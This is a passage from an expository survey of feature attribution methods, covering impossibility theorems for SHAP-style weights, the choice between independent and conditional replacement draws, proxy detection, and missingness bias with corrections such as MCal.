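Weights can mislead even when there is no threshold. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a single feature x, which averages 0 across the population with a standard deviation of 1. The score is 2 − (x − 1)². A person with x = 1 scores 2, and the average score is 0, so the weight of x is +2. The model can't give a score higher than 2, so any change to x would lower this person's score. Yet they might reasonably try to raise x further, because it is above average and its weight is positive.

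If the model's score is 2x instead, the same person still scores 2, the average is still 0, and the weight is still +2, but a higher x does raise the score. Someone who sees only the weight can't tell which of the two models produced it, so they can't tell whether to raise x.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a general problem for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its weights add up to the difference between the score for this case and the average score over a baseline, a chosen set of reference cases. It is linear if the weights it gives for a sum of two models are the sums of the weights it gives for each, and multiplying a model by a constant multiplies those weights by the same constant. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds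 up a feature's effects along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a model with one feature. Completeness fixes the weight, which must equal the score at x minus the average score over the baseline.
2. Choose how the model behaves near x. The score may rise, fall or stay flat as x increases.
3. Change the model far away from x, at values that occur in the baseline. This moves the average, and with it the weight, but leaves the behaviour near x as it was.
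4. By choosing the distant change, give the rising model and the falling model exactly the same weight.
5. For several features, build the model as a sum of one-feature functions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients give no weight to a feature that a function ignores, so linearity makes it possible to treat each feature separately.

Weights can be no better than guessing for telling an auditor whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. Suppose the auditor answers by tossing a biased coin that comes up "yes" 70% of the time. The auditor will be right 70% of the time when the true answer is yes and 30% when it is no, a total of 100%. No rule for turning weights into answers can guarantee a higher total across all the models in the class.

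The theorem covers several common uses of weights. One is predicting how the score responds to small changes to the input. Another is recourse, which means working out whether a person should raise or lower a feature to get a better result. A third is checking whether a model depends on a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an image.

### Where the theorem does not apply

The proof needs a class of models flexible enough to change in one region without changing in another. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere. Lundberg and Lee show that when the features of a linear model are independent, a feature's SHAP weight is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Unless that difference is zero, anyone who knows it can recover the coefficient and predict the effect of any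 change to the feature.

The theorem also requires that the baseline include cases outside the neighbourhood the question concerns, and that the features be continuous or have more than a few possible values. It therefore mostly doesn't apply to word-based classifiers, because a word is either present or absent, with no distant third value at which to alter the model. For such data, the three rules with identical weights are the more serious objection.

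The guarantee also concerns the worst case, so the theorem doesn't imply that weights mislead for most trained models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, read it as a warning against overly general assumptions about the model. They prove a more encouraging result for smooth models and methods that are complete and linear, give unused features no weight, and change the weights only slightly when the model changes slightly. Each weight is then close to the model's slope multiplied by the distance from the baseline, with an error that depends on how sharply the model curves. An analyst who knows that a model is nearly linear can therefore draw conclusions from the weights that would be unsafe for an unknown neural network. Taimeskhanov and Garreau would give up completeness and keep linearity.

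Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model for it directly. To find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, an auditor can run the model on many inputs close to the applicant's, some with higher and some with lower incomes, and compare the scores. Repeated runs take little compute for a credit-scoring model, though perhaps not for a very large neural network. Removing a set of words and checking whether the filter still flags the page is also a direct test. The theorem doesn't apply to it because the tester observes the answer instead of inferring it from a summary, but the test shows only the effect of removing those words.

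### What defenders of weights can still claim

Weights contain information that sets leave out. In the example with a score of 22, removing A3 lowers the score by 20 points. The irreducible set would be {A1, A2} whether or not A3 was in the model, so someone who saw only the set could not tell that A3 accounted for most of the score. This would matter to a lender that uses the score to set an interest rate, or to a developer who wants to know how much a model depends on one source of data.

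Whether weights help people in practice is less clear. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP weights represent but still used them to judge whether a model was ready for use. Another study they cite found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct. These findings are compatible with Lundberg and Lee's, because people may divide credit much as SHAP does and still draw the wrong conclusions from its weights.

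Defenders can also concede that a weight has no meaning apart from the choices made in computing it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) do so in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which explanations of the same prediction often ranked the features quite differently, with a median rank correlation below 0.5. In their view, asking which method is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. Better reporting has limits, however, because *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at the same time.

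In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) propose keeping Shapley's formula but changing the quantity it divides among the features. In one example, a model has two yes-or-no features. If A1 is 1, the score is 1 whatever A2 is. If A1 is 0, the score is 1.5 when A2 is 1 and −0.5 when A2 is 0. When both are 1, A1 alone guarantees the score, but SHAP's definition gives A1 a weight of 0 and A2 a weight of 0.25. The average score is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with only A1 known and 1.25 with only A2 known. Learning A1 therefore raises the average by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second, and these changes average to 0.

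Létoffé and colleagues replace the average score with a simpler value, which is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they do not. A1 then gets a weight of 1 and A2 gets 0. They compared the five highest-ranked features under their method and under SHAP on 11 datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset about irises.

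Their change also fixes the weights for the most complicated of the three rules, where each feature now gets one third and A3 no longer looks irrelevant. But the formula still divides the credit equally between two features under both the "or" and "and" rules, giving weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, even though either feature alone guarantees the decision under "or" and only the pair guarantees it under "and".

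## What should stand in for the missing evidence

Explanations by sets and explanations by weights both depend on what replaces the evidence a tester removes. The tester can use a fixed value, draw a value from the data without regard to the rest of the case, or draw one that fits the rest of the case.

### The options

Let x be the case, f the model, S the features the tester keeps and R the features the tester removes. With a fixed replacement, the score for the incomplete case is

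u(S) = f(x_S, b_R),

which combines the kept values with those of a reference case b, such as all zeros or the average of every feature. Researchers still use fixed values widely for images and text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests explanations of models that answer questions about pictures, blurs parts of the picture and replaces words in the question with a padding token, a filler symbol.

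A fixed value is easy to use, but the result can depend on arbitrary details such as how the data are coded. In their survey of Shapley algorithms, Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With a replacement value of 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, even though both versions of the model give everyone the same score. Using the average avoids this problem, but the average of a yes-or-no feature such as gender is a value between the two, which no one in the training data has.

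With independent draws, the tester fills the gap from other cases and averages the results:

u(S) = average of f(x_S, z_R) over all cases z in the data.

With fitted draws, the tester uses only cases that match the features that remain:

u(S) = average of f(x_S, z_R) over the cases z for which z_S = x_S.

Suppose the tester removes the driving-licence entry from a 15-year-old's record. Independent draws take the replacement from anyone in the data, including many adults who drive, so the model often scores a 15-year-old with a licence. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) uses this combination as an example of an impossible input. Fitted draws take the replacement only from other 15-year-olds, none of whom has a licence. Much of the literature calls independent draws "marginal" or "interventional" and fitted draws "conditional" or "observational".

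The table adds some less common options.

| What fills the gap | How the tester obtains it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Picks zero, an average or a blurred patch | The value may itself be evidence |
| Even draws | Picks any value in the feature's range with equal chance | Rare values count as much as common ones |
| Separate draws | Takes each missing feature from a different case | Breaks every link between features |
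| Independent draws | Takes all missing features from the same random case | Breaks the links between missing and kept features |
| Fitted draws | Takes the missing features from cases that match the kept ones | Hard to estimate |
| Nothing | Trains a new model without the feature | Explains a different model |

Fitted draws are hard to estimate because the data contain few exact matches. If a person is 5.879 feet tall, there may be nobody else of that height. The tester could accept anyone within 0.025 feet, but even then few people will match on 20 features at once. The tester could instead assume that the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, but the estimates will be wrong if they don't. Another option is to train a second model, either to generate plausible values for the missing features or to predict the first model's average output from incomplete inputs. Chen and his co-authors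 consider these two uses of a second model the most promising approaches, but they warn that the accuracy of any of these estimates is hard to check because the true averages are unknown except in very simple cases.

### Two features that are always equal

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of how much the choice of replacement matters. A model has two features that are always equal, either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. The input to explain is (1, 1), so the output is 1.

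Suppose the tester removes the first feature and keeps the second. Independent draws replace the first feature with 0 half of the time, so the expected output falls to 0.5. Fitted draws use only cases in which the second feature is 1. The first feature is also 1 in all of those cases, so the expected output stays at 1.

| Features kept | Expected output, independent draws | Expected output, fitted draws |
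|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent draws, the first feature adds 0.5 in either order and the second adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. With fitted draws, whichever feature comes first in the order adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so both Shapley values are 0.25.

The choice also changes which sets of evidence reverse a decision. Suppose a system acts when the expected output is above 0.8. With independent draws, removing the first feature is enough to stop it, so the only irreducible set contains just that feature. With fitted draws, removing either feature alone does not stop it, and the only irreducible set contains both.

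When the tester removes the first feature in this example, half of the independent draws produce the input (0, 1), which never occurs. Fitted draws avoid this, but they give half the credit to a feature the model ignores.

### The argument for independent draws

Janzing and colleagues think it is a mistake to credit the second feature. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output and distinguish those inputs from the real characteristics they describe. A person's age may affect their income and health, but a tester can change the number for age and leave every other number alone. Independent draws simulate this intervention, so the tester doesn't need to know how the characteristics affect one another.

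Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with fitted draws, then used independent draws as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and his co-authors argue that SHAP should have been defined with independent draws in the first place. They therefore object to later work that tried to improve SHAP by approximating fitted draws more closely.

Rozenfeld derives the weights for a linear model with two correlated features. If both features have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, ρ is their correlation, and β₁ and β₂ are the model's coefficients, then fitted draws give the first feature a weight of

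φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

Independent draws give only the first term, β₁x₁. If the model ignores the first feature, β₁ is zero, but fitted draws still give that feature a weight of ρβ₂x₁/2. Rozenfeld shows that this is the average of the weight that would be right if the first feature caused the second and the weight that would be right if the second caused the first. On this reading, fitted draws treat every correlation as causation in both directions, which Rozenfeld considers a fundamental error. Impossible inputs are a practical problem by comparison, and better data or models might reduce it.

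Janzing and his co-authors also tested linear models on simulated data and smartphone measurements, and found that independent draws gave more accurate weights. But they took the correct weight to be the coefficient multiplied by the input's distance from its average, which is the number independent draws always give for a linear model. The experiments therefore measure how far fitted draws depart from that standard, but don't support the standard itself.

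### The argument for fitted draws

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that the formula inside a model can be a poor guide to its behaviour. In the example of the two equal features, a model that outputs the second feature and a model that outputs six times the first minus five times the second both give the same answer as the original in every case that can occur. Fitted draws give all three models the weights 0.25 and 0.25. Independent draws give 0.5 and 0 for the original, 0 and 0.5 for the second model, and 3 and −2.5 for the third.

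A developer could exploit this to hide a model's reliance on sex. Suppose the first feature is a person's sex and the second is a perfect substitute for it. If the developer rewrites the model to use only the substitute, independent draws will give sex a weight of zero, although the model treats every man and woman exactly as before.

Frye and colleagues showed that something similar can happen with real data. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. With independent draws, the overall weight of sex fell to zero. With fitted draws, the explanations of the two networks were similar.

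Their second argument is that independent draws give the model inputs it was never trained to handle. They tested this on simulated data in which the correct explanation was known. Each case had 20 features that normally agreed with one another, but in 1% of cases the first five disagreed with the rest. A model learned to detect these outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation should give those five features the five largest weights, but a quarter of the explanations from independent draws failed to do so when there was very little noise, and two thirds at the highest noise level. The error rate was far lower with fitted draws. Independent draws did worse because they mixed values from different cases, which created new outliers that the model detected.

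Covert and colleagues also argue, on more theoretical grounds, that only fitted draws are consistent with the standard rules of probability. In the example of the equal features, someone who knows that the second feature is 1 can be certain that the output is 1, but independent draws give an expected output of 0.5.

Fitted draws can also show which features are informative about the outcome itself, if the model is good. Frye and his co-authors trained a model to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 combinations of the ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. These average gains agreed with the weights that fitted draws had produced for the original model.

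### Loans, mortality and leukaemia

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named the two positions in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They argue that independent draws are true to the model, fitted draws are true to the data, and the right choice depends on the application.

In their first example, a bank refuses a loan and the applicant wants to know what to change, so the explanation should describe the bank's model. The researchers trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by their weights. They then set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much further when they followed the ranking from independent draws.

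This test could hardly have come out differently, because the researchers measured risk in log odds, and on that scale the weight from independent draws equals the change they were recording. The result confirms that fitted draws are a bad guide to this change, which real applicants can rarely make on its own.

A second model predicted whether people in a US health survey would die within five years. It used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). The researchers included BMI in the explanation anyway. BMI received no weight with independent draws, but with fitted draws it received a noticeable weight and the other features received less, because BMI is correlated with features that the model does use. Whether this is an error depends on what the reader wants to know. The weight would mislead a doctor who thought it meant that the model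 took BMI into account, but it could also reveal that a model indirectly depends on a trait its developers had left out.

The third application is cancer research, where the model is used only to learn about biology. The researchers measured 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a type of linear regression that tends to select one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking the genes by the weights from fitted draws found more of the 40 than ranking them by the weights from independent draws, because fitted draws also gave weight to genes the lasso had ignored.

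But the researchers also got this benefit another way. They replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that itself spreads its coefficients over correlated features, and used independent draws. This was about as effective and took seconds, while preparing the fitted draws took six hours. So even someone who wants to learn about the data may do better to train a different model than to change the replacement values.

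### Detecting proxies for protected traits

A model can discriminate by race or sex without using either as an input. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) defines proxies as features that correlate with protected attributes, such as a name on a résumé or the combination of sites in someone's browsing history. Deleting the protected attribute does little to prevent discrimination if other features contain the same information. In redlining, the classic case, lenders avoided whole neighbourhoods and so disadvantaged the minorities who lived there.

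Researchers were looking for such indirect influence before the dispute about SHAP began. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) removes a feature's influence from the data, including the part that reaches the model through proxies, and then tests the model without retraining it. *Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and Friedler, 2019) introduced an audit that also identifies which proxies affect the prediction for a given person.

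Fitted draws can give weight to a feature the model doesn't take as input, which makes a related test possible. If a lender's model has no input for race, an auditor who has data on race can include it in the explanation and see whether it receives a weight. Chen, Janizek and colleagues propose this use but point out that simpler methods, such as checking which inputs correlate with the trait, can also find proxies.

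A weight for race would show that race is informative about the model's output, but not why. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) cites a US Federal Reserve definition under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with a demographic group. A postcode might meet this definition, but a record of missed payments probably would not, even if missed payments were more common in one group. Fitted draws could give race a weight in both cases, so an auditor would have to check separately whether the feature predicts default among people of the same race.

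The size of the weight is also unreliable. Kumar and colleagues show that, with fitted draws, adding a duplicate of a feature changes the weights of all the features, even if the model behaves as before. Two auditors could therefore report different results for the same model if one counted a protected trait and its perfect proxy as two features and the other counted them as one. In the example of the equal features, the first feature's weight is 0.5 if it is the only one in the explanation and 0.25 if its copy is included. With 100 identical copies, each would get 0.005, so an auditor who looked at only one of them would see almost no weight.

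Independent draws avoid this problem because a copied input that the model ignores gets zero weight and doesn't change the other inputs' weights. But independent draws miss the indirect influence that the auditor is looking for. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two methods a catch-22.

### Splitting the weight in two

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, apply one simple model to two situations. In a court, the model predicts that a convict who has reoffended before will reoffend, and earlier reoffending is correlated with race. They argue that the explanation should give race no importance, to show that the model isn't racially biased. In a hospital, the same model predicts a heart attack if the patient has a high heart rate, which is correlated with obesity. Here they want the explanation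 to give obesity some of the importance, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and so the predicted risk.

Their solution is to use fitted draws but divide each weight into a direct part and an indirect part, which works through other features. When a feature joins the ones already known, the direct part is the change in the expected output from setting that feature alone, with the unknown features left as they were. The indirect part is the further change from learning more about the unknown features. For the two equal features, the first gets a direct part of 0.25 and an indirect part of 0, while the second gets a direct part of 0 and an indirect part of 0.25. A judge could look at the direct part for race and see that it is zero, while a doctor could look at the indirect part for obesity.

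This is more informative than a single number, but it doesn't fully answer either question. In the court example, the zero shows that race is not an input, which can be found out without a Shapley value, but it doesn't show whether earlier reoffending is acting as a proxy for race. In the hospital example, the calculation would be the same if a third factor caused both obesity and a high heart rate, in which case losing weight might not help.

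The patient's question is about causes in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) addresses it by adding assumptions about which features affect which others, so that the replacements change only when a real cause has changed. It also separates direct from indirect effects. Michiels and his co-authors agree that causal relations are more intuitive than correlations, but they use correlations because the causal relations are often unknown. That is a sensible reason, but the patient still can't use the result as advice.

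### What researchers should report

Practitioners have not settled on one answer. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use independent draws by default. But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes fitted draws as standard. Two people who report "the SHAP value" of a feature may therefore mean different quantities.

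The choice of replacement values often matters. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) replaced independent draws with values from similar cases and found that feature rankings changed moderately. They changed most for strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude in housing data.

Sarpong and Commey recommend independent draws as the default for tabular data, with a discussion of fitted draws when features are linked in a meaningful way, for example because one is calculated from another. Several items on their checklist concern replacement values. They ask researchers to state

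- the reference case, or the set of cases from which replacements come and how many they used;
- whether the draws are independent or fitted, or whether the method uses a single fixed value;
- which known problems are likely to affect the result.

The checklist's sample report explains a credit model with 14 features. It specifies independent draws from 1,000 training cases and notes that income and the ratio of debt to income are correlated at 0.71, which may distort their weights. A researcher could follow the checklist in only a few sentences. Readers could then see when two explanations differ because of the replacements, but they would still not know which explanation to use.

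### Does the choice depend on the question?

Many researchers now think there is no single right answer. *Null importance* (2026) describes feature importance as "a family of questions" and asks researchers to say first what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. For the two equal features, choosing a question settles the dispute. If the question is whether overwriting the second feature would change the output, independent draws correctly give it zero, because the output would stay the same. If the question is whether knowing the second feature helps to predict the output, fitted draws correctly give it some credit, because it does help.

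The disagreement returns when a question could have either meaning. An auditor who asks whether a model "uses" sex may want to know whether sex appears in its formula or whether it treats men and women differently in practice. Janzing and Rozenfeld have the first meaning in mind, and Frye and his co-authors the second. Both sides can reasonably say they are explaining the model, so it is misleading to call only one of them "true to the model". Michiels and his co-authors make a similar objection, arguing that fitted draws are true to both the model and the data.

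Neither kind of draw is suitable for some questions, because a distribution of replacement values doesn't contain causal knowledge or a standard of fairness. A refused applicant needs causal knowledge to learn what would happen after a real change in their life, and a regulator needs a standard of fairness to decide whether a correlation with race has a legitimate explanation.

Even a procedure that suits the question can be unreliable. Someone who wants to know about the model's formula has good reason to prefer independent draws, but must then rely on the model's output for cases such as a 15-year-old with a driving licence. The training data included no such person, so the model's score for one may reflect little more than chance.

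## Whether a model's answers on incomplete inputs mean anything

Most models learn only from complete inputs. When a tester blacks out part of a photograph or replaces a word with a filler symbol, the input becomes out-of-distribution (unlike the training data), but the model still returns a score. If the score falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the model's reaction to the blacked-out area or filler symbol.

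The problem is mild for some data. Anna's record still looks ordinary with 83 places instead of 85, and a web page without the word "welcome" is a normal web page. The problem is worse for images, running text and tables of measurements, because real examples rarely have missing parts.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random squares in photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a widely used neural network that recognises a thousand kinds of object. With half of each picture gone, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph covered in black squares slightly resembles. The network also changed its predictions quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first.

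This made explanations from LIME, a popular method, almost useless. LIME hides many combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the scores, which gives each region a weight. Jain and colleagues ran it with the hidden regions filled with each of eight colours in turn, and the top-ranked regions agreed from one colour to another hardly more than random regions would. They also found that hiding the regions ranked highest by the network's own explanations changed its prediction no more often than hiding those ranked highest for a different network, or regions picked at random.

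### Why the response to a blank is arbitrary

Researchers had worried about this for years, usually because nobody can tell whether a score fell because the input lost information or because it was unlike the training data. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) thought this argument too weak. They pointed out that the cause is clear for a given trained model, because the tester replaced some features and the prediction changed. Asking what would have happened if the model had been trained on inputs with blanks means asking about a different model.

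Hase and colleagues' own objection is that explanations from a model that has never seen a blank are "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. People expect an explanation to show how the model learned to treat a word as evidence for or against a decision. But this model has learned nothing about blanks, so its response to them depends largely on the random numbers that set its weights before training and on its prior, meaning the tendencies that come from its design and settings instead of from the data.

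One example is a language model that judges whether single words are positive or negative. To remove the evidence, the tester swaps the word for a filler symbol, so a word's importance is its score minus the symbol's score. The symbol never appeared in the task's training data. Suppose the model gives "dreadful" a 95% probability of being negative. If it happens to give the symbol 90%, the word seems to contribute 5 percentage points. If a copy trained from different random starting values also gives "dreadful" 95% but gives the symbol 20%, the word seems to contribute 75 points.

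Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, which are very small language models by present standards, on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding how one sentence bears on the truth of another. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured the fall in accuracy. Replacing the words with the filler symbol, or setting the model to ignore them, lowered accuracy the least. Setting the words' numerical codes to zero lowered it by up to 10 points more. The worst method, which averaged over plausible substitutes from a second language model, often scored more than 10 points below the best. The researchers removed the same words for each method, so these differences must come from what took the words' place.

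To fix this, they added a copy of every training example with the same correct answer but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words left. Accuracy on incomplete inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

The new training also changed how much the evidence seemed to matter. In a task with yes-or-no questions about a passage, the researchers searched randomly for the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Hiding those words lowered confidence by an average of 56 points in ordinary models, but only 32 in the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push a model to an extreme score. This could distort a search for evidence that reverses a decision, because the search tries many artificial inputs and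 keeps those with the largest effect.

The experiments show that models handle incomplete inputs badly, but don't directly measure how much a prediction's explanation varies with the random starting weights. The claim that it varies is therefore supported mainly by argument.

### Measuring missingness bias

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image model that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, and still found it when shown only part of the relevant region. But when the researchers blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible, the prediction changed to "healthy". A removal test would count those patches as a reason for the diagnosis. The errors also ran in one direction, with predictions for masked scans shifting towards "healthy" even when the researchers avoided masking the central patches, where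 a tumour was most likely to be.

Missingness bias is a systematic shift of this kind. Sridhar and colleagues measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and on masked inputs:

missingness bias = Σ p′(k) × ln[ p′(k) / p(k) ].

The sum runs over all classes k, where p(k) is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class k and p′(k) is the corresponding share of masked inputs. The tester masks an input by blanking each feature at random with a fixed probability. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. If a two-class model classifies 50% of complete scans and 80% of masked scans as healthy, the bias is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the shares stay the same, the bias is zero.

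The measure is convenient because it can be computed without knowing the correct answers, but it only compares how often the model gives each answer with and without masking. If masking changed some predictions from tumour to healthy and an equal number from healthy to tumour, the bias would be zero. The bias can also be high for a model that behaves sensibly. A radiologist guessing from a completely black scan would always name the most common diagnosis. If a model gives that diagnosis for 60% of complete scans and for every black one, its bias is 0.51.

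Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, study miscalibration, a related fault that can distort the scores even when the predicted class is right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. They found that image and tabular models were badly calibrated on inputs whose missing parts had been replaced with blurred, zero or average values. For the tabular models, the error tended to grow with the number of features replaced.

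Decker and colleagues also proved how this affects a test that tracks the loss. For the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, the apparent usefulness of a set of features is

bias of the fully masked prediction + information about the right answer − calibration error.

Features can therefore look less useful than they are because the model is overconfident or underconfident when given only those features.

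### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing a value. Deletion is the loss of the information the value carried about the input, and spoofing is the effect of the false information the replacement adds. The replacement may make the model treat the input as a different but ordinary case, as when a foreign card payment becomes a domestic one. It may also contradict the rest of the input, as with the 15-year-old who has a driving licence, and push the model into a state it never reached in training. In the brain scan example, the effect is nearly all spoofing, because the masked patches contained little information to lose.

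They work mainly on parts inside a model, such as the layers of a language model, but the distinction applies equally to inputs. Their solution is to use the replacement that does the least harm. Let M(x) be the model's normal output and M(x, a) its output when the value a replaces the part under test. The best constant is then

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between M(x, a) and M(x).

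The tester uses the same constant for every input, so the constant can't carry information about any particular input, and deletion is complete. Zero, the average and a random draw from another case delete just as much, so any further damage they do must come from spoofing. A random draw can't have a lower expected loss than a*, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, and no constant has a lower expected loss than a*.

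Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives something to someone the model has to name. For the median component, replacing it with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using the average and 18% as much as using a random draw. So on this task, at least two thirds of the effect measured with the usual replacements for a typical component was spoofing.

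The best constant doesn't remove all spoofing, because every possible value may carry information that the model uses. It is also best only on average. In a fraud system where most payments are legitimate, the best constant for location may still be a place the model associates with legitimate payments.

### Filling the gap or teaching the model to expect it

A remedy for missingness bias should delete the information without leaving a gap that the model treats as evidence. One approach is to fill the gap with plausible content. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) used a generative model to fill the removed regions of photographs, which approximates fitted draws.

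In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a model that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay. They replaced the seals with ice or water in 44 images, and the detections disappeared in 36. They also moved the seals onto new backgrounds, including offices and cities, and the model missed them in only 42 of 660 images. These results are good evidence that the model responds mainly to the seals and not to their surroundings.

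Replacing the seals with boats was less successful. Only 20 of the 44 edits contained a convincing boat, and the model classified half of those as seals. The model may confuse boats with seals, or the painted boats may have kept some of the seal's outline. Similar-looking boats could also give opposite results.

An infilling model may be biased in what it puts in a gap, and it may alter other parts of the picture. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) checks for the first problem by repeating the edits with a very different infilling model, and its main finding held. This is a sensible precaution, but it adds to an already long computing time. Generating 50,000 images with the software used for the seals can take five days on one graphics processor, so Aghakishiyeva and colleagues recommend the method for investigating failures and not for routine checks. Infilling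 may be even harder to use on text. Plausible substitutes did worst in the experiments on BERT and RoBERTa, perhaps because an invented word is new evidence, and some language models can detect edited passages.

The alternative is to train the model on incomplete inputs. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the patches removed, LIME's explanations of the new network finally did better than random regions. Another method, "remove and retrain", deletes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset and trains a new model on the rest. If the new model does much worse, the features were useful. This takes a lot of computation, and the gaps can reveal the correct label, as *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) mentions. If an explanation method always ranked the centre highest in scans with tumours and the edges highest in healthy ones,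 the new model could diagnose patients from the position of the gaps.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid repeated retraining by training the original model to handle inputs with any part missing. When they train RoBERTa for a task, they leave half of each batch complete and mask a share of each input in the other half, drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%. Accuracy on complete inputs did not fall across 16 datasets. Training took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and it was sometimes unstable for the larger version of RoBERTa on two artificial datasets.

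With every word masked, ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the specially trained models did as well as that guess. Madsen and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity on masked inputs with their activity on held-out examples. The two were consistently similar only in the specially trained models. This similarity doesn't prove that masked inputs are in-distribution, but most earlier work had assumed they were without testing it.

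Some architectures can handle incomplete inputs without special training. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and can process any subset of them, so the tester can leave patches out instead of painting them black. Jain and colleagues found that most of such a model's predictions stayed the same when large parts of the picture were missing, and that when a prediction did change, the new one was usually related to the old one.

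Sridhar and colleagues had less success. Their version of this technique reduced missingness bias only slightly for two kinds of medical image and increased it for brain scans. They also tested XGBoost, which builds models from decision trees and accepts missing values. Using that feature increased the bias on two of three tables of medical data. This is probably because a tree sends a missing value down a default branch, and if the training data had no missing values, there was no basis for choosing that default.

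### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues propose leaving the model alone and correcting its outputs. Their method, MCal, uses the raw scores that a classifier computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities:

1. Run the model on a set of complete inputs and record the class it predicts for each.
2. Mask a fixed share of each input's features, run the model again and record the raw scores z, one per class.
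3. Find the matrix W and the vector b that make the corrected scores, Wz + b, best match the classes from step 1. The best match has the lowest cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the recorded class falls.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other shares of masked features.
5. When explaining a prediction, correct the output for each masked input with the W and b for the nearest share.

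The correction Wz + b is an affine map, in which the matrix W rescales and mixes the scores z, and the vector b adds a constant to each. With four classes of brain scan, the correction has 20 numbers. Every local minimum of the penalty is also a global minimum, so standard optimisation finds the best correction of this form. In the researchers' tests, fitting took at most five seconds.

Suppose half of a scan is masked and the model's raw scores are 1.0 for "tumour" and 1.8 for "healthy". If the correction for masking half the scan adds 1.5 to the tumour score, the scores become 2.5 and 1.8, and the prediction returns to "tumour".

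The table gives the missingness bias on eight medical datasets.

| Data | Uncorrected | Retrained on gaps | Architecture that accepts gaps | MCal |
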